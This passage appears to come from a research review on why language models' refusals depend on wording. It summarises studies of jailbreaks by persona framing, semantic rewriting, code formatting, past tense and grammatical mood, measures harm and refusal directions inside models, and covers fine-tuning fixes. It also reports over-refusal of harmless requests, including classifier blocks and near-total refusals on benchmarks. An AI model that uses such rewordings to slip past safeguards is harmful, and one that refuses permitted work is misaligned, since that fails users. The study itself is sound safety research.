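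Alarming vocabulary accounts for little of the effect. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, removing alarming words from harmful prompts left a Qwen model's refusal rate at 100% and its harm score at 0.98. With both numbers at or near their maximum, a small effect might not have shown, so the researchers repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less reliably. Its refusal rate fell from 66% to 59%. The small drop fits Karne's results, where going from blunt to direct wording changed far fewer outcomes than going from direct to indirect.

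The strongest current models may also depend less on wording. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests models as household agents, which see a scene and receive an instruction that would be dangerous to carry out. The researchers reworded the instructions evasively and retested each model on the scenes where it had refused the original. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra still refused 92 to 100% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Luna and 17% for Kimi K3. The stronger models identified the dangerous object in the image, while the weaker ones relied on the vague instruction and complied mainly because they didn't recognise the harm. However, a text-only request has no image to supply what the wording leaves out.

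### Three types of rewording, three internal patterns

Other rewordings affect the two signals differently. In *HARC*, researchers from Microsoft and two Chinese universities compared three types: persona framing, which gives the model a role to play; semantic rewriting, which changes how the request itself is phrased; and code formatting, which presents the request as a programming task. They used prompts that had succeeded in getting harmful answers, and measured harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the template tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the readings at layer 27 looked like this:

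| Prompt | Harm reading for the prompt | Refusal reading for the prompt | Harm reading during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona framing | High | Low | High |
| Semantic rewriting | Below harmless requests | Raised | High |
| Code formatting | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Moderate |

Persona framing is the clearest case in which the model detects harm but does not refuse. Semantic rewriting lowers the harm signal, as softer wording did in Karne's experiment. With code formatting, neither the harm signal nor the refusal signal distinguishes the request from a harmless one before the answer begins.

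Semantic rewriting raised the refusal reading, yet the model answered the requests, which is hard to explain if the refusal direction controls refusal. In Gemma, by contrast, Karne found that the refusal reading fell along with the harm reading. The models and rewordings differ, so both results may be right. It is also possible that this refusal direction picks up something else in late layers, or that the signal was above zero but too weak to produce a refusal.

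The pattern is less clear in Qwen2.5-7B. In the main comparison, persona framing and semantic rewriting both had moderate to high readings on both directions, but the paper again describes the harm reading for semantic rewriting as negative in its layer-by-layer analysis. Code-formatted requests looked much like harmless ones in both models.

### Persona framing with the request left unchanged

The surest way to keep a request the same is to change only the text around it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did this with four persona framings in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests without a framing, depending on the model and benchmark, and at most about 10% on average with one.

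To see what happened inside the models, the researchers subtracted the mean activation for the harmless requests from the mean for the harmful ones. They did this once without the framing, giving a vector $r$, and once with it, giving $\delta$. They then calculated how much of the original difference survived:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the difference is as strong as before in its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. For example, if the framing changes the difference from $r = (3, 4)$ to $\delta = (3, 0)$, then $\rho = 9/25 = 0.36$.

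On one benchmark, the framings removed some refusals but not others in three models. In these models' late layers, $\rho$ for the requests that were no longer refused was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request's own tokens, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens before the answer. So most of the distinction between harmful and harmless was still present at the request, but little of it remained a few tokens later. The unframed prompts also had a standard system message that the framed ones lacked, which could have affected the comparison. But Gemma showed the same pattern, and its prompts differed only in the framing because it accepts no system message.

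For requests that the models still refused, $\rho$ at the template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30, so the framing had removed about 70% of the difference there without stopping the refusal. The gap between the two outcomes was fairly small, with $\rho$ at about 0.1 for answered requests and about 0.3 for refused ones.

Interventions provide better evidence that the template tokens matter. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference, $r - \delta$, to those tokens at a single layer, the best settings restored refusal in every case. They treat this result as exploratory because they calculated the correction from the same requests they tested it on. A later experiment in Llama-3.1-8B used separate test requests. The researchers replaced the output of three layer-15 attention heads at the template tokens with the same heads' output from a run without one part of the framing. The rate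 of harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points (95% interval 50 to 63).

Layer 15 is close to the commitment point for harm that Reblitz-Richardson found in the same model. Persona framing may therefore interfere near the point where information about harm normally becomes a signal to refuse. The heads' role is specific to the tested framing, and Chowdhury and colleagues did not find a complete pathway from the heads to the refusal.

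Restoring refusals this way doesn't restore the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In a related experiment, the researchers shifted the activations at the template tokens towards their average on prompts without the same part of the framing. This raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma, which suggests that much of the shift's effect was to make the models refuse more in general.

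### Harm recognised during the answer

The high harm readings during answers in *HARC* come from a second pair of directions. The researchers averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: refusals of harmful requests, harmful answers to the same requests, and harmless answers to harmless requests. They obtained the harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction. With $\bar h$ for each average, and before scaling to length 1, the directions are

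$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{answer}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{answer}} = \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}.$$

Semantic rewriting is the best example of late recognition. The harm reading for the prompt was lower than for harmless requests, but while the model was writing its answer, the reading resembled that of an openly harmful exchange. Persona framing produced an equally high reading during the answer, but it isn't a case of late recognition because the harm was already detectable in the reading for the prompt.

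The size of the late signal is uncertain because the researchers measured each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which favours high values. The harm direction also separates harmful text from harmless text, so it will respond to the content of a harmful answer almost by definition. The signal therefore shows that information about harm is present, but not that the model has judged that it should stop writing the answer.

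The refusal readings during these answers were also high, which is even harder to interpret because the refusal direction separates refusals from harmful answers and should give harmful answers a low reading. In Qwen, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, so harmful content alone would raise the refusal reading considerably. In Llama, the similarity was only 0.27, so overlap explains less of the high reading.

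The researchers conclude that these signals come too late to redirect an answer that the model has already started. Their measurements don't test this, because the researchers did not intervene at different points in the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, inserted template tokens could still make well-trained models refuse deep into a harmful answer, which suggests that delay alone doesn't prevent refusal. Late recognition therefore leads to a harmful answer only if the model also fails to act on the harm it has recognised, which is the second explanation.

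### Training the two signals to rise together

If a model can register harm without refusing, training might be able to link the two. The method in *HARC*, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both directions. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{refusal}}$ the equivalent for refusal at the template token, and $m$ a target value. The losses for harmful and harmless requests are

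$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}}),$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{refusal}}).$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and a harmful request has a harm similarity of 0.6 but a refusal similarity of 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. If the two similarities were swapped, training would strengthen only the harm signal.

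The researchers apply the same losses during the answer, using the directions from the first 32 tokens. Two more loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests in writing and to keep its predictions for harmless ones close to the original model's. Training gradually changes the activations, so the researchers recalculate the directions every 200 steps.

They compared the result with the original models and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The first column of numbers below gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over four attack methods. The second gives the same percentage for code formatting alone. The last gives the percentage of harmless but alarming XSTest requests that the model refused.

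| Model | Harmful answers, average | Harmful answers, code formatting | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coupled | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coupled | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

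Coupling made the models safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, and it also led them to refuse fewer harmless requests. This second improvement may be due in large part to the term that preserves predictions for harmless requests, because ordinary fine-tuning had no such term.

The name "coupling" also overstates what the loss does. Its two parts raise the harm and refusal signals separately, and nothing in the loss makes one depend on the other. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, but this could happen without the harm signal causing refusal. The researchers could test for a causal link by lowering the harm signal in the trained model and checking whether the refusal signal also falls.

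The method helped least with code formatting. The researchers explain that activations nearly at right angles to both directions give the loss almost no gradient to work with. The mathematics points the other way. If $\theta$ is the angle between an activation $h$ and a direction $v$, then

$$\lVert\nabla_h \cos(h, v)\rVert = \frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

which is largest at a right angle. A likelier reason is that requests formatted as code look harmless inside the model, so what it learns from other harmful requests doesn't carry over to them. The loss for harmless requests may even work against it by pushing similar activations away from both directions.

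The researchers also trained versions with the coupling losses applied only to the prompt or only to the answer. Each version reduced harmful answers about as much overall as the full method, though they differed in which attacks they stopped. The answer-only version's success suggests that a model can learn to act on harm it recognises late. However, all tokens pass through the same weights, so training on the answer may also have changed how the model processes the prompt.

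### Grammatical form and a claim affirmed after a question

Some rewordings leave the harmful content fully visible and change only the grammar. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful instructions into seven other grammatical forms, including different tenses, and gave each version to 16 chat models ten times. Each model's worst form raised the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer by 15 to 71 percentage points compared with the original instructions.

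A classifier they trained on the models' activations for the original instructions identified harm in every form with about 70% accuracy. They conclude that the models recognise harm regardless of grammar. The result supports this only weakly, since guessing would give 50%. The accuracy also combines harmful and harmless prompts, so it could stay the same if the classifier missed more harmful prompts and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones.

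Their steering experiment adds causal evidence. In a small Gemma model, they found a learned feature in layer 5 that activates on imperative verbs. Amplifying it made the model refuse all 97 of the reworded harmful requests that it had previously answered, compared with 18% for random features at the same strengths. A high rate was expected, because they had chosen a strength that pushed the refusal signal above its usual level for refusals. Amplification also made the model refuse roughly half to two thirds of the harmless but suspicious requests that it had answered. When they suppressed the feature in harmful instructions, the model gave a harmful answer to only 8%. Imperative grammar therefore contributes to refusal in this model, but the model usually still refuses without it.

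Xu and colleagues compared a harmful claim written as a statement, as a question, and as the question followed by an affirmation. The statement and the affirmed question both endorse the claim, but the question alone doesn't. The researchers wanted to know whether restoring the endorsement also restores the refusal. Image generators were more willing to depict the affirmed question than the statement. Xu and colleagues couldn't inspect those systems, so they studied the effect in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, using only text.

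Across 108 matched sets, the model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions. In 13 sets it refused the statement but answered both the question and the affirmed question. Its responses to the affirmed questions in these 13 sets all endorsed the original claim, so it had combined the question and the affirmation correctly.

For these 13 sets, the researchers calculated the remaining difference between the statement and the affirmed question at layer 52 of 64, over the last 21 prompt tokens. With $z$ for the activations at those tokens,

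$$m = z(\text{statement}) - z(\text{affirmed}).$$

Adding $m$ to the affirmed version restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases, so the difference at those tokens affects refusal. The high success rate is not surprising, because $z(\text{affirmed}) + m$ equals $z(\text{statement})$. The intervention therefore replaces a large block of late activations with those from a prompt that the model refused.

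Splitting the difference in two was more informative. One part lay along the direction in which turning the statement into a question had moved the activations, and the other part was at right angles to it. The first part restored refusal in 11 of 13 cases and the second in none. A toy version with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number is above 5:

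| Prompt and intervention | Activation | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | (6, 0) | Yes |
| Question | (0, 0) | No |
| Affirmed question | (4, 3) | No |
| Affirmed question plus $m = (2, -3)$ | (6, 0) | Yes |
| Affirmed question plus the part along the question direction, (2, 0) | (6, 3) | Yes |
| Affirmed question plus the other part, (0, −3) | (4, 0) | No |
| Question plus the part along the question direction, (2, 0) | (2, 0) | No |

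The affirmation recovers two thirds of the drop caused by the question, which isn't quite enough to restore refusal. In the real model, on 105 other samples, it recovered 63% of the drop in the refusal signal. The last row also matches the experiment, where adding the same part to the plain question never restored refusal because the question started further from the threshold. When the researchers added the missing distance along the refusal direction, refusal returned in 11 of 13 cases.

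The average of the 13 differences also restored refusal on 11 of 15 new prompts, while random vectors of the same size restored it on at most two. The average caused refusals on 2 of 26 harmless prompts. These samples are small, and the researchers chose the cases because the model's behaviour on them was inconsistent, so the counts aren't estimates of how often the effect occurs.

### Which rewordings fit which explanation

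Indirect wording and semantic rewriting fit the first explanation, that the model doesn't recognise the harm, better than the others do, because the harm reading fell in both cases. Code formatting fits it too, since neither signal separated those requests from harmless ones before the answer. The main doubt is whether a lower reading means less recognition. Asking the model could help settle this, since the chat models in Wang and colleagues' study recognised harmful prompts that the probes had missed. If Gemma also called the indirect requests harmful when asked, the first explanation would have to change to say that the model can recognise the harm but fails to do so while preparing an ordinary answer.

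Persona framing is the best-supported case of the second explanation, that the model recognises the harm without acting on it. The request's words stay the same, the harm signal largely survives at those words, and changing activations at the template tokens restores refusals. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some prompts lower the refusal signal without reversing the model's judgment of harm. Translation also fits, at least in Sarvam-30B, although the harm signal was somewhat weaker outside English. The affirmed questions give narrower evidence, because the model recognised that the message endorsed the claim, but endorsement is not harm. It is therefore less certain that the model recognised how harmful the message was. For grammatical form in general, the evidence of recognition is weaker still.

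The third explanation, late recognition, applies to semantic rewriting and, to a lesser degree, to code formatting. It adds to the first explanation, because harm can only register late if it failed to register earlier. It also helps explain the results of the coupling method, which links harm to refusal. In Llama, coupling cut harmful answers to one method of semantic rewriting from 47% to 6%. Coupling should have had little effect if the rewritten requests carried no usable signal of harm at any point. The reduction could come from harm that the model registers while answering, or from a signal in the prompt that the original harmfulness direction missed.

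A single type of rewording can also work in more than one way. Of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, 24% (about 80) had a higher harm reading than 99% of ordinary messages. Failure to recognise the harm is a poor explanation for why Gemma answered these requests, even though it fits the average.

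## Training experiments: why learned refusals follow wording

In Karne's experiment, softer wording lowered the harm reading even though the aim of the request stayed the same. A common explanation is that many of the harmful requests used to teach refusal state their aim openly, in similar sentences, with words that are rare in the ordinary training requests. The training loss only measures whether the model gives the right response to each example, so if harm and a typical wording always occur together, the model can rely on either and may partly learn the wording.

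A toy model shows what follows from this. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let $c$ be 1 if the request has the typical wording. The model refuses when

$$z = w_h h + w_c c + b$$

is above zero. Here are two sets of weights it might learn:

| Request | $h$ | $c$ | $z$ with $w_h=2$, $w_c=2$, $b=-2$ | $z$ with $w_h=4$, $w_c=0$, $b=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, typical wording | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
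| Harmful, unusual wording | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless, typical wording | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless, unusual wording | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

If the training data contain only the first and last kinds of request, both sets of weights fit them equally well. If both weights start at zero, training keeps them equal, because $h$ and $c$ have the same value in every example and their weights therefore get the same updates. The model is then on the borderline between refusing and complying for harmful requests in unusual words and for harmless requests in typical ones. The gap in the data can therefore lead the model to comply with the former and refuse the latter, and adding examples of either missing kind should help with both errors.

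### Mismatched generalization and the tense experiment

The argument goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which calls the first error mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can follow some requests that resemble nothing it has learned to refuse. The paper's clearest example is requests written in an encoding that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had evidently learned to read. It distinguishes this error from competing objectives, where a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its safety training.

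Wei and colleagues could not see either company's training data, so they had to assume that the safety examples contained no encoded requests. They also warned that larger models might make the problem worse, because pretraining would give them more abilities for safety training to cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the idea, describing it as safety training that overfits to the patterns in its examples.

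Testing this explanation properly requires changing the training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that putting harmful requests in the past tense made many chat models of the time much more likely to comply. They then tried to correct this in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 reworded versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. They set aside 50 other requests for testing. They used the same 394 refusals throughout but varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in with them, from about 19,300 down to about 900.

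| Refusals as a share of the training examples | Reworded harmful requests answered | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A request counts as answered if any of 20 attempts succeeded. In the 2% mix, compliance fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only 3, so the model was not just refusing more of everything. What it learned also carried over to requests it had not seen in training. This is good evidence that the model was capable of refusing such requests but had lacked training examples of them.

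Reducing compliance to zero led to more over-refusal, at 22%. The toy model doesn't predict this, since adding harmful examples in unusual words should make harm a better guide to whether to refuse and wording a worse one. But the fine-tuning data apparently had no harmless requests on the same topics, so the model could have learned to refuse the topics themselves.

A useful control would be to fine-tune on 394 refusals of the same requests in their original tense. If that reduced compliance just as much, the lack of past-tense examples in refusal training would not be the explanation. The harmless requests in the over-refusal test matched the harmful ones in topic, but they weren't questions about the past. A model trained to refuse past-tense requests might well start refusing innocent questions about history, and this test would not detect it.

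### Harmless requests that resemble the training examples

XSTest called the opposite error, over-refusal, "lexical overfitting". *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) explains this as sensitivity to certain words rather than to meaning, and cites OR-Bench's finding that safety and over-refusal are strongly correlated across models.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced this error to particular training examples. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful request, so that a request about burgling an office filing cabinet became one about opening it legally to retrieve documents. They call what remains a refusal trigger. GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger at three levels. The first kept every object and action but changed the words, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop several.

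The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that originally refused very little. With $\alpha$ for the weight on refusals, they minimised

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{refusals}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{ordinary answers}}.$$

These are the percentages of harmless prompts that the model refused:

| Harmless prompt | Before fine-tuning | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
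| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The fall from 71% to 45% fits the idea that refusal spreads from the training examples to requests that resemble them. However, the refusal rate hardly changed at level 1, where the words were different but the content was the same. The model had therefore learned something closer to the subject matter of the harmful requests than to their exact words, so "wording" is too narrow a term for what its refusals follow.

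This safety training was also unusually crude. In a related experiment, the same model was fine-tuned on refusals and about 22,000 ordinary examples, and it then refused 96% of grade-school maths problems. Few of those problems can resemble a harmful request, so much of the over-refusal must have had a more general cause. Milder over-refusal may be common early in training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed a small Qwen model through safety fine-tuning and found that its probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases.

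Xue and colleagues also compared a fine-tuned Llama 2 model's activations at the last token, from layer 15 onwards. Harmless requests that the model refused were more similar to the triggers than those it answered. They take this as evidence that triggers anchor refusals in the model's internal representations. But the model also refused nearly all the triggers, and by those layers the last token already carries information about the coming response. Two requests may therefore have similar activations just because the model is about to refuse both.

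### Single words and close paraphrases

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how strongly individual words push a model towards refusal, using eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. To find a direction in each model's activations, they made two versions of a prompt, one ending in a harm-related word and the other in a neutral word of similar length, and took the difference between the two versions' activations just before the answer. Averaging over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words removed most of what was specific to any one prompt or pair.

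With $\hat\mu$ for the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the score of a word $w$ is the average shift it causes along that direction over a set of prompts $P$:

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big(h(p+w)-h(p)\big)\cdot\hat\mu.$$

The researchers calculated this score for 71,583 words in Qwen3.5-4B, using 48 harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest. They then tested 40 words on new prompts. Words from the bottom 1% of the ranking lowered the refusal rate by about 17 percentage points, and words from the top 1% raised it by about 37. The rank correlation between the scores and the 40 effects was 0.92, and it ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 in the other seven models.

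Appending a word may change what a prompt asks for. When Qwen3.5-4B refused a harmless prompt with a high-scoring word at the end, 98.6% of its refusals treated the word as part of the request, as a person might. The better test therefore replaced a word already in the prompt. In harmless prompts from OR-Bench, replacing the highest-scoring word with a synonym lowered refusals by 5 to 29 points, depending on the model, while replacing an inert word with a synonym lowered them by 1 to 5. Only language models checked whether the synonyms preserved the meaning.

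The same kind of substitution lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points, but a classifier found at most a 0.04 rise in harmful responses, so many of the prompts that were no longer refused still didn't get harmful answers. For a quarter of the harmful prompts, every available synonym was also associated with harm. In those cases the word and the harm are hard to separate even in principle, so a model that reacts to the word isn't making a mistake.

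People are poor at guessing what a model has learned about words. The researchers picked 24 words that they expected to lower refusal in Qwen3.5-4B, including professional and educational ones, but none of the groups did so significantly. Word rankings also varied between models, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.81, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, rewrote whole prompts instead. Their dataset, ParaGuard, starts from 2,000 prompts from over-refusal benchmarks and adds five paraphrases of each, for about 10,000 prompts after filtering. For every prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had answered and gave each pair a score,

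$$0.4\,d + 0.1\,q + 0.5\,u.$$

Here $d$ is the average difference between the token embeddings of the two prompts, $q$ is the difference between the probabilities the model assigned to their tokens, and $u$ is the difference in how predictable the prompts were to the model overall. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score is at least 0.75.

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate among refused prompts |
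|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refuse equally often but that Mistral's refusals are far less consistent across paraphrases. Their score is a doubtful measure of consistency. It rises as the refused and answered prompts share fewer tokens, which is when a different response is least surprising. The search for similar prompts also covers the whole dataset, so the answered prompt may not be a paraphrase of the refused one. A simpler measure would be the share of the 2,000 groups in which a model refuses some versions and answers others.

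The filters are also loose. A paraphrase needed an embedding similarity of only 0.60 to its original and an automated risk score between 0.30 and 0.70, a range that does not guarantee it is harmless. ParaGuard makes a good case that an overall refusal rate hides how refusals are distributed, but the synonym test is better evidence that wording causes refusals.

### How the training refusals are written

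Models learn from the answers paired with harmful requests as well as from the requests themselves. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the requests fixed and varied only the form of the refusal. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Each refusal had two parts, a stock statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and a rationale that explains the problem. Some models learned from both parts and others from only one.

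These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful requests come from two benchmarks, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and the harmless ones from XSTest:

| Training refusals | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2%, 2% | 39% |
| Statement only | 3%, 2% | 48% |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 3%, 3% | 58% |
| Statement at the end | 2%, 4% | 60% |
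| Rationale only | 2%, 6% | 71% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4%, 5% | 80% |

Removing the stock sentence raised the share of harmless requests that Mistral-7B answered from 49% to 75%. All these models were trained on the same harmful requests, so the wording of the requests can't account for the difference.

A plausible reason is that when refusals share a fixed opening, the first token of the answer becomes a yes-or-no label for refusal, which the model can predict from a few alarming words in the request. A rationale such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" has to match the request, so the model needs to identify what the user wants. This fits Qi and colleagues' claim that safety training acts mainly on the first few answer tokens.

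An opening that isn't a refusal can have the same effect. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the model answered only 44% of the harmless requests. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one helped, but the model still answered only 55%, fewer than with no statement at all.

They also tested whether models learn to associate the stock sentence with particular words. They chose five keywords and trained one model for each, including the sentence only in the roughly 51 examples that contained that keyword. On harmless requests with the word "shoot", the model trained with the sentence in "shoot" examples answered 72%, while the other four answered 88 to 90%. For "drug", the figures were 70% and 80 to 86%. For "money", they were 36% and 42%. Rationale-only training gave 60% on the "money" requests, so only 6 points of the 24-point drop, or three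 requests out of 50, are due to the keyword.

The researchers also examined which words affected the model's first token, and their findings agree with these results. For 79 harmless XSTest requests, they judged that the influential words were meaningful parts of the request in 78 cases after rationale-only training, but in only 7 after training with the stock statement. In 48 of the other 72 cases, the model trained with the stock statement depended mainly on risky words.

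Commercial models may already be moving away from stock refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models apologise less when they refuse, and that OpenAI's have shifted towards evaluating the request and redirecting the user. These findings describe the models' answers, and the training examples behind them could have changed for other reasons.

### Current models and their input filters

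The chat models that Klerings and colleagues tested in 2026 were still sensitive to grammatical form, including tense, while the strongest models in *Look Before You Jump In* mostly withstood evasive wording. Neither result shows whether the models' training examples covered these wordings, because the leading companies don't publish their safety data.

Over-refusal has changed more clearly. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal benchmarks as close to saturated for the models it tests, which include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also separates refusals written by a model from blocks by a classifier that screens its input. Of 7,664 prompts, the classifier blocked 794 for Opus 5 and the model itself refused 790. The source datasets had labelled 517 of the blocked prompts harmless.

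So about half of that system's refusals can't tell us anything about what Opus 5 learned from its refusal examples. Other evaluations have run into the same difficulty:

- In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 returned an empty refusal for almost every case in a rare-disease benchmark, and its accuracy score rested on six responses. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none of the cases.
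- In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate text-based environments, Fable 5 refused 80% of items and Opus 5 refused 64%. The figure for each of their successors, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, was 41%. Over 99% of the refusals cited restrictions on cyber content.

A classifier can also overfit to wording, as Karne's experiment with Qwen3Guard suggested. Its errors come from its own training data, so fixing the chat model's training examples would not correct them. Researchers who study a commercial system through its answers need to distinguish the classifier's refusals from the chat model's.

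### Rival explanations

Some rewordings may make a request more innocent. A question about how people did something in the past could come from a historian, and a good answer may contain less usable detail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion raise this possibility. Reasoning summaries from OpenAI's o1 models often described a reworded request as possibly harmful but then justified answering it because it was historical. Many of the resulting answers were also less useful to an attacker. In these cases, the model detected the possible harm despite the unfamiliar wording, but used that wording as evidence that the request was more innocent, often giving it too much weight.

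Some softer requests lose their refusals because they are more innocent, but the graders in Karne's study found that softer requests usually obtained what the original had asked for. Innocence also can't explain why models refuse harmless requests in XSTest, which are no more dangerous for containing the word "shoot".

The link between words and refusal could also come from pretraining. Tsatsos's probes could already detect harm in base models, and models also learn from ordinary text which subjects people decline to discuss. Zhang and colleagues, who ranked the refusal-prone words, say their study doesn't show that safety training created the ranking, and they suggest repeating the measurement at checkpoints during training. Kim and Kim avoid this problem by starting from the same base models and changing only the refusals. Pretraining may supply the associations, but the form of the refusals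 used in training affects how much the model relies on them.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that refusal training in English carries over to other languages because pretraining gives translations similar internal representations, whereas different tenses need distinct ones. Sarvam-30B is hard to explain this way, because its refusals often failed to carry over from English even though its harm directions were nearly parallel across languages.

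The most direct challenge comes from models with identical training. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026, researchers started from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs on each. They gave every resulting model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, for 150 models of a billion parameters. Each model answered 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times. The prompts used known attack methods rather than plain paraphrases. The researchers then calculated how well the rates at which two models failed to refuse each prompt agreed, after correcting for sampling noise:

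| What two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run, pretraining data and safety data | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data and safety data | 0.811 |
| Safety data only | 0.779 |

The second figure is much lower than the first, so the training data alone doesn't determine which prompts fail. Changing the pretraining data as well makes little further difference. The random seed isn't responsible either. When the researchers repeated a pretraining run with the same seed, tiny differences in computation were enough to reduce the average correlation to 0.844. When two models came from different runs on the same data, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both in only 27% of comparisons.

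These results limit the training explanation without refuting it. A correlation of 0.811 means two runs still share about two thirds of the variation between prompts ($0.811^2 = 0.66$). All the models in the main comparison learned from the same safety data, so the shared variation could come from that data or from some prompts being hard for any model. Copies of one base model trained on different safety data would help separate these two causes.

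The part that varies is also roughly what we would expect from the toy model. Where the training examples don't distinguish harm from its typical wording, several sets of weights fit them equally well. Small accidents of training can decide which set a model ends up with, and therefore how it responds to requests that the examples leave open.

The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, though this estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 12 to 70%. The particular pretraining run accounted for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. A developer could therefore lower a model's average failure rate by changing its pretraining data and still be unable to predict which prompts will get through.

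### What broader examples repair, and what they cost

The tense experiment filled one gap in the data by adding harmful requests in an unusual form. Xue and colleagues filled the other, with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. They turned the refusal triggers into 248 harmless training examples with helpful answers, and compared these with about 22,000 general-purpose examples. These are the percentages for the Llama 3 model:

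| Test | Before fine-tuning | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Borderline harmless requests refused | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Grade-school maths problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless OR-Bench requests refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

A small number of well-chosen examples helped far more than a large general set, but their closeness to the harmful requests mattered. With the level 2 and level 3 rewrites as training examples, the model refused 55% and 60% of general user questions, about as many as with the general set. Every refusal rate in the table for this model is higher than before fine-tuning, and the model still refused more than half of the borderline harmless requests. These results don't support Xue and colleagues' claim that their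 method reduced over-refusal to below its starting level.

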